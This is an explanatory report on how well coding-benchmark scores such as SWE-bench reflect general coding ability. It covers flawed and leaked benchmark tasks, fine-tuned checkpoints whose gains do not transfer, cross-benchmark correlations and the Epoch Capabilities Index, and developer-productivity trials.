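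Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise. On GSO, GPT-5.2 ranked above Claude Opus 4.5 by solving 28 tasks instead of 27, a gap that a second run could easily reverse. GPT-5's rank differs more, at seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When the minimum ratio is set to 0.5, it falls to fifth on SWE-fficiency, so most of its apparent advantage there came from the scoring rule.

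## Does a higher SWE-bench score mean a model is better at other coding tasks?

It depends on why the score is higher. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that test whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects, and people often treat its scores as a measure of general coding ability. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that developers had trained specially for this kind of task. The training raised their SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 percentage points, but in 18 of 28 comparisons on other coding tasks, the models did worse than the ones they started from. A new general-purpose model that beats an older one usually does so on several kinds of task, though not always on all of them.

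### From short functions to real bug reports

HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and hidden tests check the result. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, JetBrains Research's summary of the study by Shibaev and colleagues, says such benchmarks are useful for quickly checking whether a model can write a snippet from a description, but don't show how it behaves in a large codebase. Even for snippets, the score depends on how thorough the tests are. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) recounts that when Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval in 2023, the pass rates of several leading models fell by 19–29% and some models changed rank.

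SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real projects instead. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or request) that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The patched code should pass a set of hidden tests, some of which the old code failed and some of which it already passed.

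Some of SWE-bench's original tests rejected correct fixes, and some of the issues were too vague to work from. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46% of those 500, so a model's score depends almost as much on Django as on the other 11 projects combined.

All 500 tasks are in Python, and each starts from a problem that someone has already noticed and described. The benchmark doesn't test planning a new program, reviewing a colleague's change, writing documentation, moving a project to a new version of a library or translating code into another language. Shibaev and colleagues include all of these in a sketch of what a broader suite might cover, though they stress that it reflects a discussion between two of them and not systematic research. Passing the tests also doesn't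 show that maintainers would accept a patch.

Benchmarks for smaller edits have similar gaps. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, the only two of more than 150 code benchmarks that met their criteria for testing edits to existing code. About 95% of the 213 problems are in Python, and none are in TypeScript, the most-used language on GitHub. Neither benchmark includes changes to documentation, build settings or routine upkeep, which make up 31.4% of the changes that human developers proposed in a large GitHub dataset. All 40 models failed the same 15 EDIT-Bench problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of those failures to faults in the benchmark, including a test with an incorrect sum.

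### SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

Developers give SWE-bench Verified much less weight than they used to. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tasks. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests required details the issue never mentioned. For instance, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue.

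The other reason is leaked answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recite the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While solving one, it recalled that a later version of Django had introduced the `edit_only` parameter, which the hidden tests required but the issue didn't.

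The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). If Fable 5 attempted all 500 tasks, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as "extremely difficult or impossible". It may have memorized the answers or become good at guessing what the maintainers wrote. Either way, the difference between 84% and 95% is weak evidence of skill at fixing bugs.

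OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks of the same general type. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, a period that began before the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation after a second audit found that about 30% of these tasks were also broken. Some were too easy because their tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The research organisation Epoch AI still lists the older benchmark, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed" and uses only 484 of the 500 tasks.

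Recent launch announcements feature other coding benchmarks. Anthropic reported Fable 5's results on FrontierCode, whose tasks require code that is correct and meets the standards of a high-quality production codebase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement features Terminal-Bench 4.0, from a series that tests agents on command-line tasks. OpenAI released its newer GPT-6.2 models in November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) notes their results on FrontierCode 2.0.

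These changes could be seen as the field correcting itself, as it did when SWE-bench made up for some of HumanEval's limits. Shibaev and colleagues are less optimistic, because SWE-bench stayed popular even after researchers raised concerns in 2024 about its leaks and weak tests. Even if the benchmark's bug reports were perfect, a higher score wouldn't show whether a model had also improved at anything else.

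### Seven models trained for SWE-bench

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular kind of work. Many papers on models fine-tuned to fix issues report results only on SWE-bench. Shibaev and colleagues consider this understandable, since conference papers have page limits and each extra benchmark takes money and effort to set up and run. But readers then can't tell whether the model has become better at coding in general or only at fixing issues.

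Claims based on benchmark scores can become broader as other people repeat them. The Qwen3-Coder team tested its general coding model on eight coding-related benchmarks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and described the results as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Another company then cited the model's SWE-bench score in a blog post as evidence that Chinese models were "winning".

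To test how far such gains extend, Shibaev and colleagues studied seven public models that developers had fine-tuned to fix issues. Each started from a model in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family with 7 or 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers took the SWE-bench scores from the developers' reports, then ran each fine-tuned model and its original on four other tests.

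Three of the tests use code from Django. Since Django makes up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, a checkpoint that had become better at working on real projects should have had a good chance of showing it here. Each test has 359 items:

- In *generation*, the model writes the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class), given a description and the rest of the file.
- In *completion*, it sees the file up to about halfway through a method and writes the rest.
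- In *repair*, it gets a file with one broken method, plus the error messages from Django's tests, and has to find the method and correct it.

An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of Django's tests for that method. The fourth test uses 341 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest puzzles. These puzzles are self-contained, so they are less similar to SWE-bench tasks. The table shows each checkpoint's gain or loss in percentage points compared with its original model.

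| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
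| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Skywork-SWE is a typical case. It scored 38.0% on SWE-bench, up from 7.0% for its original model, which means it fixed about 155 more of the 500 issues. On the Django tests, it solved 17 more generation items than the original model, but 9 fewer completion items and 20 fewer repair items. It also solved 3 fewer contest problems. Across these four tests, it solved 15 fewer of the 1,418 items overall.

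Six of the seven checkpoints got worse at repair. This is the most surprising result, because repair is the closest of the four tests to fixing a reported bug.

The 18 losses in 28 comparisons make the harm look more widespread than it was. Two checkpoints, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes ignored the instructions about how to present an answer. They account for 7 of the 18 losses and about 87% of the net fall on the Django tests. The other five checkpoints had 11 losses and 9 gains, and their Django scores fell by an average of only 1.6 points. The study is therefore better evidence that training for SWE-bench brought no general improvement than that it made the models worse at coding.

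Some of the small changes may also be noise, since each model attempted each item only once. In the published results for the generation test, the original model solved 230 items and SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 239, with 213 in common, so SWE-agent-LM-32B gained 26 items and lost 17. If the training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur roughly one time in five. Skywork-SWE's net gain of 17 items would be much harder to explain by chance if about the same number of its answers changed.

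In the same data, choosing a model by its SWE-bench score can mean choosing one that does worse on other coding tests. SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 40.2% on SWE-bench, against 23.0% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model without the special training. On LiveCodeBench, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 25.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 61.0%. The ranking can change even between models without this training. Qwen3-32B beats the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 16 points on SWE-bench but trails it by almost 17 on the completion test.

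### Lost ability or the wrong format?

A model can fail an item because it can't write the code, or because it formats correct code in a way the testing program can't read. Models trained as agents learn to wrap their output in tags and other markup, but the Django tests require a plain block of Python.

Shibaev and colleagues looked at every Django item that an original model solved but its checkpoint failed. Format and parsing problems, including bad indentation, caused 47.2% of these failures. The other 52.8% came from mistakes in the code itself, such as wrong results. The 52.8% figure doesn't measure a net loss of ability because it leaves out the items that checkpoints newly solved.

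The most extreme case is SWE-agent-LM-7B, whose score on the generation test fell from 52.9% to 5.8%. On 113 items that the original model had solved, the testing program couldn't run the checkpoint's answer, mainly because of the added tags. Another 54 items had indentation errors. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the model had lost the ability to write short methods. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained on the same collection of tasks, mostly kept to the requested format and scored slightly higher than its original model. The smaller model would still cause problems in an ordinary code editor, but a better prompt or a program that strips out the tags might solve much of this.

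The opposite happened when the researchers ran the generation task through SWE-agent, a program that lets a model open files and run commands one step at a time. They set a limit of ten steps.

| Model | Without tools | With SWE-agent, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.8% | 24.5% |

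With the tools, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 31 points higher than its original model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on a task that its developers hadn't targeted. The training did carry over, but probably as skill in using the tools. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could write most of the methods when it was shown the file directly, but almost none when it had to find its way there step by step. Skill with the tools may also explain much of the gain on SWE-bench itself, because developers usually run that benchmark with similar tools.

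Ten steps were too few to fairly test what the models could eventually do. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, close to its score without tools. The researchers had no budget to run the other models for that long, so it is unclear how much of the 31-point lead would remain. The main comparisons all leave out agent tools. This isolates the ability to write code, but it doesn't measure any improvement in using tools, which matters a great deal to people who run models as agents.

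### Training on one Django task at a time

The public checkpoints differ in their training data and methods, so it is hard to tell why one did better than another. Shibaev and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They made six new models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one Django task at a time, with 3,180 examples of each task. To keep the answers from leaking, they made sure no class in the test items was a parent or descendant of a class in the training examples. The table again shows changes in percentage points.

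| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |
| 7B, generation | +5.3 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | +13.1 | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | +23.1 | −0.3 |

All six models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they trained for, but they got worse in 13 of the 18 other comparisons. A researcher who tested only the training task would have missed these declines. The three Django tasks use the same version of Django and the same tests, so familiar code was not enough to make a gain carry over.

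Both models trained on repair also got better at generation, but both models trained on generation got worse at repair. Repairing a method involves writing a correct version of it, so training on repair may give some practice in generation, while training on generation gives no practice in finding a fault. The answer format probably matters too, because generation and repair both require a whole method, while completion requires only the missing lines. The two models trained on completion had the largest losses on repair, and Shibaev and colleagues attribute the smaller one's low scores to overfitting to the completion format.

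The experiment shows the effects of narrow training, but it doesn't rule out broad gains from fine-tuning, because none of the six models was trained on a mixture of tasks. The researchers also used standard settings without searching for better ones, and more careful training might have done less damage.

The Django tests are also a narrow sample of coding, since half of the methods in them have four lines or fewer. The lack of improvement on these tests and on LiveCodeBench is enough to refute the claim that SWE-bench gains reliably carry over to other coding tasks, but not to show that they never do. Shibaev and colleagues speculate that the lack of improvement may extend to other kinds of coding, since they found it on both benchmarks.

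### The case of DeepSWE-Preview

DeepSWE-Preview is the clearest exception among the public checkpoints, and the only one with more gains than losses. It gained one item on generation and three on completion, which could easily be noise. On repair, it solved 16 more items than its original model, while most of the other checkpoints solved fewer than theirs.

The difference may come from how the model was trained. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task itself and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. In imitation training, a model learns to reproduce recorded solutions, including their style and format. Reinforcement learning might disturb a model's other abilities less, because the model practises on its own output.

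DeepSWE-Preview is only one checkpoint, so it can't settle the question. It is also the only one of the seven that started from Qwen3-32B, which was already much better than the older Qwen models at contest problems. A proper comparison would train the same starting model both ways on the same tasks, then test both versions on tasks neither had trained on. Even DeepSWE-Preview's gain is modest compared with its 19.2-point rise on SWE-bench, and it came on the test that most resembles fixing a bug.

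### Larger models

The seven checkpoints are small and old by late-2026 standards. Shibaev and colleagues also ran eight proprietary models to check that their Django tests were solvable, and the results give some idea of how larger systems compare. The table shows pass rates for six of the eight models.

| Model | Generation | Completion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.6% | 64.9% | 61.8% |
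| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 51.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 78.3% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.0% | 76.6% | 78.3% |

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on all three tests, by 8 to 18 points. Improvements this broad are common between generations of large models, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that a big gap on one coding benchmark usually reflects a real difference in ability. They object to using a single score to choose between models that have similar scores or were specially trained for the benchmark.

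Newer models aren't better at every task, however. Gemini 3 Pro was 27 points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at completion but 7 points worse at repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse at completion than the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which scored 60.2%.

Broad gains in large models also don't prove transfer, because their developers train them on a wide range of tasks. GPT-5 may be better at repair because practice on other tasks helped, or because OpenAI trained it on repair too. The reason may not matter to someone choosing a model, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether training on bug reports improves coding in general, which can't be determined from pass rates alone.

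The choice of benchmark can still affect which large model looks better. In the June 2026 results in the R&D World table, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 83.4% to Opus 4.8's 82.7%. The type of task is not the only possible cause, because the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may have distorted the first comparison and GPT-5.5 ran the second with OpenAI's own command-line tool. Even so, the ten-point lead at fixing issues would have been little reason to choose Opus 4.8 for command-line work.

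## When can a narrow result stand for a wider ability?

A narrow result is a reasonable guide to a model's wider ability if nobody trained the model specially for the test and researchers have already tested similar models widely. The strongest argument for generalising from a narrow benchmark is that language models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, so a few tests can predict the results of many others. But this evidence comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that a particular change to one model improved anything beyond the test.

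### How closely scores agree

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. The benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions, and tasks that resemble paid work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

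Statisticians often summarise such a table by finding the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Zhu's data, this sum, the *first principal component*, accounts for 79.4% of the variance. In random data of the same shape, it would exceed about 15% only one time in twenty. Factor analysis, a related method that separates what tests share from what is specific to each, found only one factor stronger than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks.

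Scores on benchmarks in different subjects correlate almost as strongly as scores on benchmarks in the same subject. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories such as coding or maths and 0.68 between them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounts for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, including HumanEval. But HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test outside the five, though that figure may rest on as few as five models.

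Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing very different models. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. Removing the part of each score that model size could explain lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

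Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations the fall could be due to chance. Someone choosing between two models of similar size from the same month should still expect less agreement between benchmarks than the 0.79 suggests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this agreement into a single number for each model. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

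$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

The slope matters when people compare gains on different benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The larger gain on ARC-AGI doesn't mean the model improved more at that kind of task.

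*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, but says this is "of course not the case". The researchers made this assumption mainly for simplicity. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, and that the index can overestimate models optimised for particular benchmarks.

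Comparing a model's general index with its index for a single domain can reveal such specialisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155. Its maths scores are as expected of a model at 160, but it does less well elsewhere. A similar gap for software engineering would be a reason not to treat a model's coding scores as a measure of its general ability. But the domain indices can't show whether coding has improved as fast as everything else, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

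### Predicting many scores from a few

If scores on different benchmarks rise together, a few benchmarks should be enough to estimate the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, using public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, estimates each missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's difficulty, and a correction based on two hidden factors. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

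Models' scores on just five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) predicted their scores on other benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points. Of the five, only Codeforces tests programming. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted made no detectable difference to the error, which suggests that a benchmark's subject mattered less than we might expect.

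The 3.93 figure underestimates the error on benchmarks that nobody has run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table, and they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. Counting known scores this way also affects their test on 27 newly released models, in which BenchPress used data only from older models. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. A typical model in the table has 31 scores. If ten of those count as zero errors, the median of all 31 is only the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors.

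The predictions can still be good enough to choose between models. When two models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, BenchPress put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. Across all untied pairs, it was right 83.8% of the time.

Zhu's study included tasks closer to paid work, such as the professional assignments in GDPval and the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The average of a model's other 11 scores explained 77% of the variance on a work-like benchmark. Three factors explained 81%, although the advantage of using several factors depended on the prediction method. The 11 scores included the other three work-like benchmarks, so this doesn't show how well academic questions alone predict performance on work-like tasks.

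The same approach can shrink a benchmark to a subset of its questions. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, estimated full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2%. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, selected 70 to 200 prompts to represent more than 61,000 from 35 benchmarks. They warn that an accurate overall score can hide errors in individual abilities. For example, if a subset overstates a model's coding score by 10 points and understates its maths score by 10 points, the average of the two is still correct.

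### A simple model of shared ability

A short equation helps to separate what these correlations support from what they don't. Suppose that system i's score on benchmark j is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,g_i + s_{ij}$$

where g is an ability that all the benchmarks share, and s is whatever is specific to that system on that benchmark. The constant a sets the benchmark's starting level, and b determines how much its scores rise with g. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a model of this kind for individual test questions. A straight line can't hold near 0% or 100%, which is one reason why the ECI uses a curve.

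In the invented example below, five models have s = 0 on both tests. Scores on test A are 20 + 10g and scores on test B are 10 + 8g, so the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. A developer then trains model 2 specifically for test A. Its score rises by 30 points on test A and doesn't change on test B.

| Model | Shared ability, g | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 26 |
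| 3 | 3 | 50 | 34 |
| 4 | 4 | 60 | 42 |
| 5 | 5 | 70 | 50 |
| 2, after training for test A | 2 | 70 | 26 |

From the first five rows, we can make a good prediction of another ordinary model's score on test B if we know its score on test A. If it gets 55 on test A, we should expect 38 on test B. For the specially trained model, the same method predicts 50 on test B, which is 24 points too high, because the training raised s on test A by 30 but did not change g.

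We can't tell this from the score of 70 on test A, because raising g from 2 to 5 would have produced the same score. But that would also have raised the model's score on test B to 50, so we need test B to distinguish the two explanations. The overall correlation isn't much help either, because it is still about 0.69 with the trained model included, and it would be higher if the table contained more ordinary models. Skywork-SWE came close to this pattern, with a large gain on SWE-bench Verified and a slight loss on LiveCodeBench.

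A correlation between test scores across models supports predicting the score of a model that nobody tuned for the test, but it doesn't show that a given change to a model raised its general ability (g).

### Why do the scores rise together?

The shared factor, g, may not be an ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations, "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. Under the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers work on all of them. In that case, g summarises how much work went into a model, and training on bug reports might improve only bug fixing.

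Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation. The post finds some weak evidence for the contingent one in the second-largest component of the scores. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 stood out on this component because they did better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and advanced maths, than their general level would suggest. This matched Anthropic's focus on agentic coding at the time. Most evidence of this kind can't settle which explanation is right, because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on.

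Unequal preparation can also explain why benchmarks rank models differently. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same preparation by fine-tuning each one on a benchmark's training examples before testing it. Across 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order without this fine-tuning and about 88% with it.

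Much of what looked like specific skill (s) was therefore a difference in preparation. The method is useful for comparing models that someone plans to fine-tune. The original scores may be more relevant to people who use a model as released, since its uneven preparation still affects the results they get.

### When a few tests don't predict the rest

Prediction from a subset relies on patterns in the scores of earlier models, and it can fail for models that don't follow them. BenchPress's typical error varied about 40-fold across models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say it can't reliably predict scores for a model with no close neighbour in the table. A checkpoint tuned for one benchmark is likely to be such a model, since it combines a high score on that benchmark with ordinary scores elsewhere.

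Models stronger than all earlier ones cause a similar problem. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods for estimating a full benchmark score from some of its questions. All became much less accurate when the new model was stronger than the models they were fitted on, and few then beat the plain average over a random sample of questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction "fails just when it is most needed", in evaluating new frontier models.

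*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) confirms this with a harder test, in which the methods learned from the weaker models on a leaderboard and then predicted the scores of the top 30%. A plain random sample did better than every structured method except one designed to correct for this kind of error. The random sample's average doesn't depend on which questions were hard for earlier models, so it doesn't rely on a pattern that is out of date for stronger ones.

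Choosing a few benchmarks to stand for the rest can also fail. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) used results from 5,452 models and found that five of the 57 subjects in the knowledge test MMLU explained about 92% of the variance in the others. But on a smaller version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no selection method was significantly better than picking benchmarks at random. One method was supposed to explain 76% of the variance by its own estimates, but its predictions were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks for the method to learn which ones were good predictors.

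Smola's result contradicts Zeng and Papailiopoulos less than it may seem to. They report a median error, which large misses barely affect, while Smola's measure squares each error, which gives large misses a lot of weight. The two studies also used different prediction methods.

Smola found that when he chose a subset of tasks without considering one group of tasks, the subset predicted performance on that group no better than a random subset did. A small set of coding tests chosen to represent Python bug fixing may therefore predict GPU programming performance no better than a random set, even if it represents bug fixing very well.

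### Conditions for generalising

For a claim about a particular change, such as a new optimiser or a round of training, better evidence than correlation is often available.

Knowing what caused a gain is a good reason to expect it on other tasks where the same cause applies. Magellan's inlining rule, for example, relied on general features of code, and its size savings carried over to other Google programs. But the explanation has to cover the specific gain being claimed, since a rule that makes programs smaller won't necessarily make them faster.

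The developers should not have tuned the system on the test. The seven checkpoints trained for SWE-bench don't meet this condition, and most of their gains didn't carry over to other coding tasks. Developers can also tune a system without training it on similar tasks. If they make 50 versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score, they are selecting for skill specific to that benchmark (s) as well as general ability (g), so the winner will probably do less well on a new test.

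A model's success rate on a set of tasks supports a claim about a wider class of tasks when the set was randomly sampled from that class and the class was stated. SeGaBench's real-world cases weren't chosen this way, so GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on them isn't an estimate of its success rate on scientific code in general.

The most direct support comes from testing on a class that the developers held out. HPCAgent-Bench did this for hardware by regrading optimised loops on a second machine, where nearly all the answers without device-specific code were still correct. One such test doesn't establish that a result holds everywhere, but it can reveal a failure that a high correlation would hide. Once developers use results on the held-out class to choose between versions, they are tuning on that class too and need a new one to check for transfer.

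## Do gains on set tasks show up in ordinary software and research work?

Gains on set tasks do show up in ordinary software and research work, but they are usually smaller there, and the early evidence was contradictory. In a 2022 trial, programmers with an AI assistant finished a set exercise in less than half the time of those without one. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI. More recent studies find gains in everyday software work, though the amount of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code. AI agents have also improved quickly at paid freelance projects in fields such as design and animation. How much AI speeds up AI research is still disputed.

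### A toy server and mature projects

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, just before its general release. The researchers recruited 95 freelancers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. The server, which the instructions described as a "toy", only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, without handling network traffic. Participants could see the twelve tests their code had to pass, and they earned more money if they worked faster.

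The Copilot group averaged 71 minutes and the other group 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%), or a 2.26× speedup. These averages cover only the people who finished, 35 in each group. Peng and colleagues warned that the benefit might vary with the task and the programming language, and that they hadn't measured code quality.

The number circulated much more widely than the warning. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the number the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. Early studies of broader groups of developers all found smaller gains.

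*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a far more realistic trial by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The table compares the two trials.

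| | Copilot trial, 2022 | METR trial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One small program, written from scratch | 246 fixes, features and other jobs in projects averaging 1.1 million lines |
| People | Freelancers with six years' experience on average | Regular contributors, typically with over a decade's experience |
| AI tools | Code suggestions from Copilot | Mainly Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
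| End of the task | The code passes twelve visible tests | The developer is satisfied and has made any changes a reviewer wants |
| Change in time with AI | −55.8% | +19% |

The 19% increase in time has a 95% interval of 2% to 39% and corresponds to a speedup of 0.84×. The later result was worse even though the 2025 tools were far more capable, which leaves the tasks and the people to explain the difference. A developer who already knows a project well has less to gain from AI help, and maintainers of a mature project may reject code that would pass a simple test. The two trials differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

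Becker and colleagues say the Copilot exercise doesn't represent most software work and is probably similar to much of the model's training data. Their own trial is narrow too, because few programmers are long-standing contributors to famous open-source projects. They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, and they say the result doesn't mean that AI is unhelpful in other kinds of work.

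Participants in both trials misjudged the effect of AI, but in opposite directions. The METR developers thought afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. The Copilot participants estimated a productivity gain of 35%, well below the measured gain. We therefore can't correct people's estimates by reducing them all by the same amount.

### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, when developers had started to use more capable agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, so the results suggest but don't establish that the slowdown has reversed.

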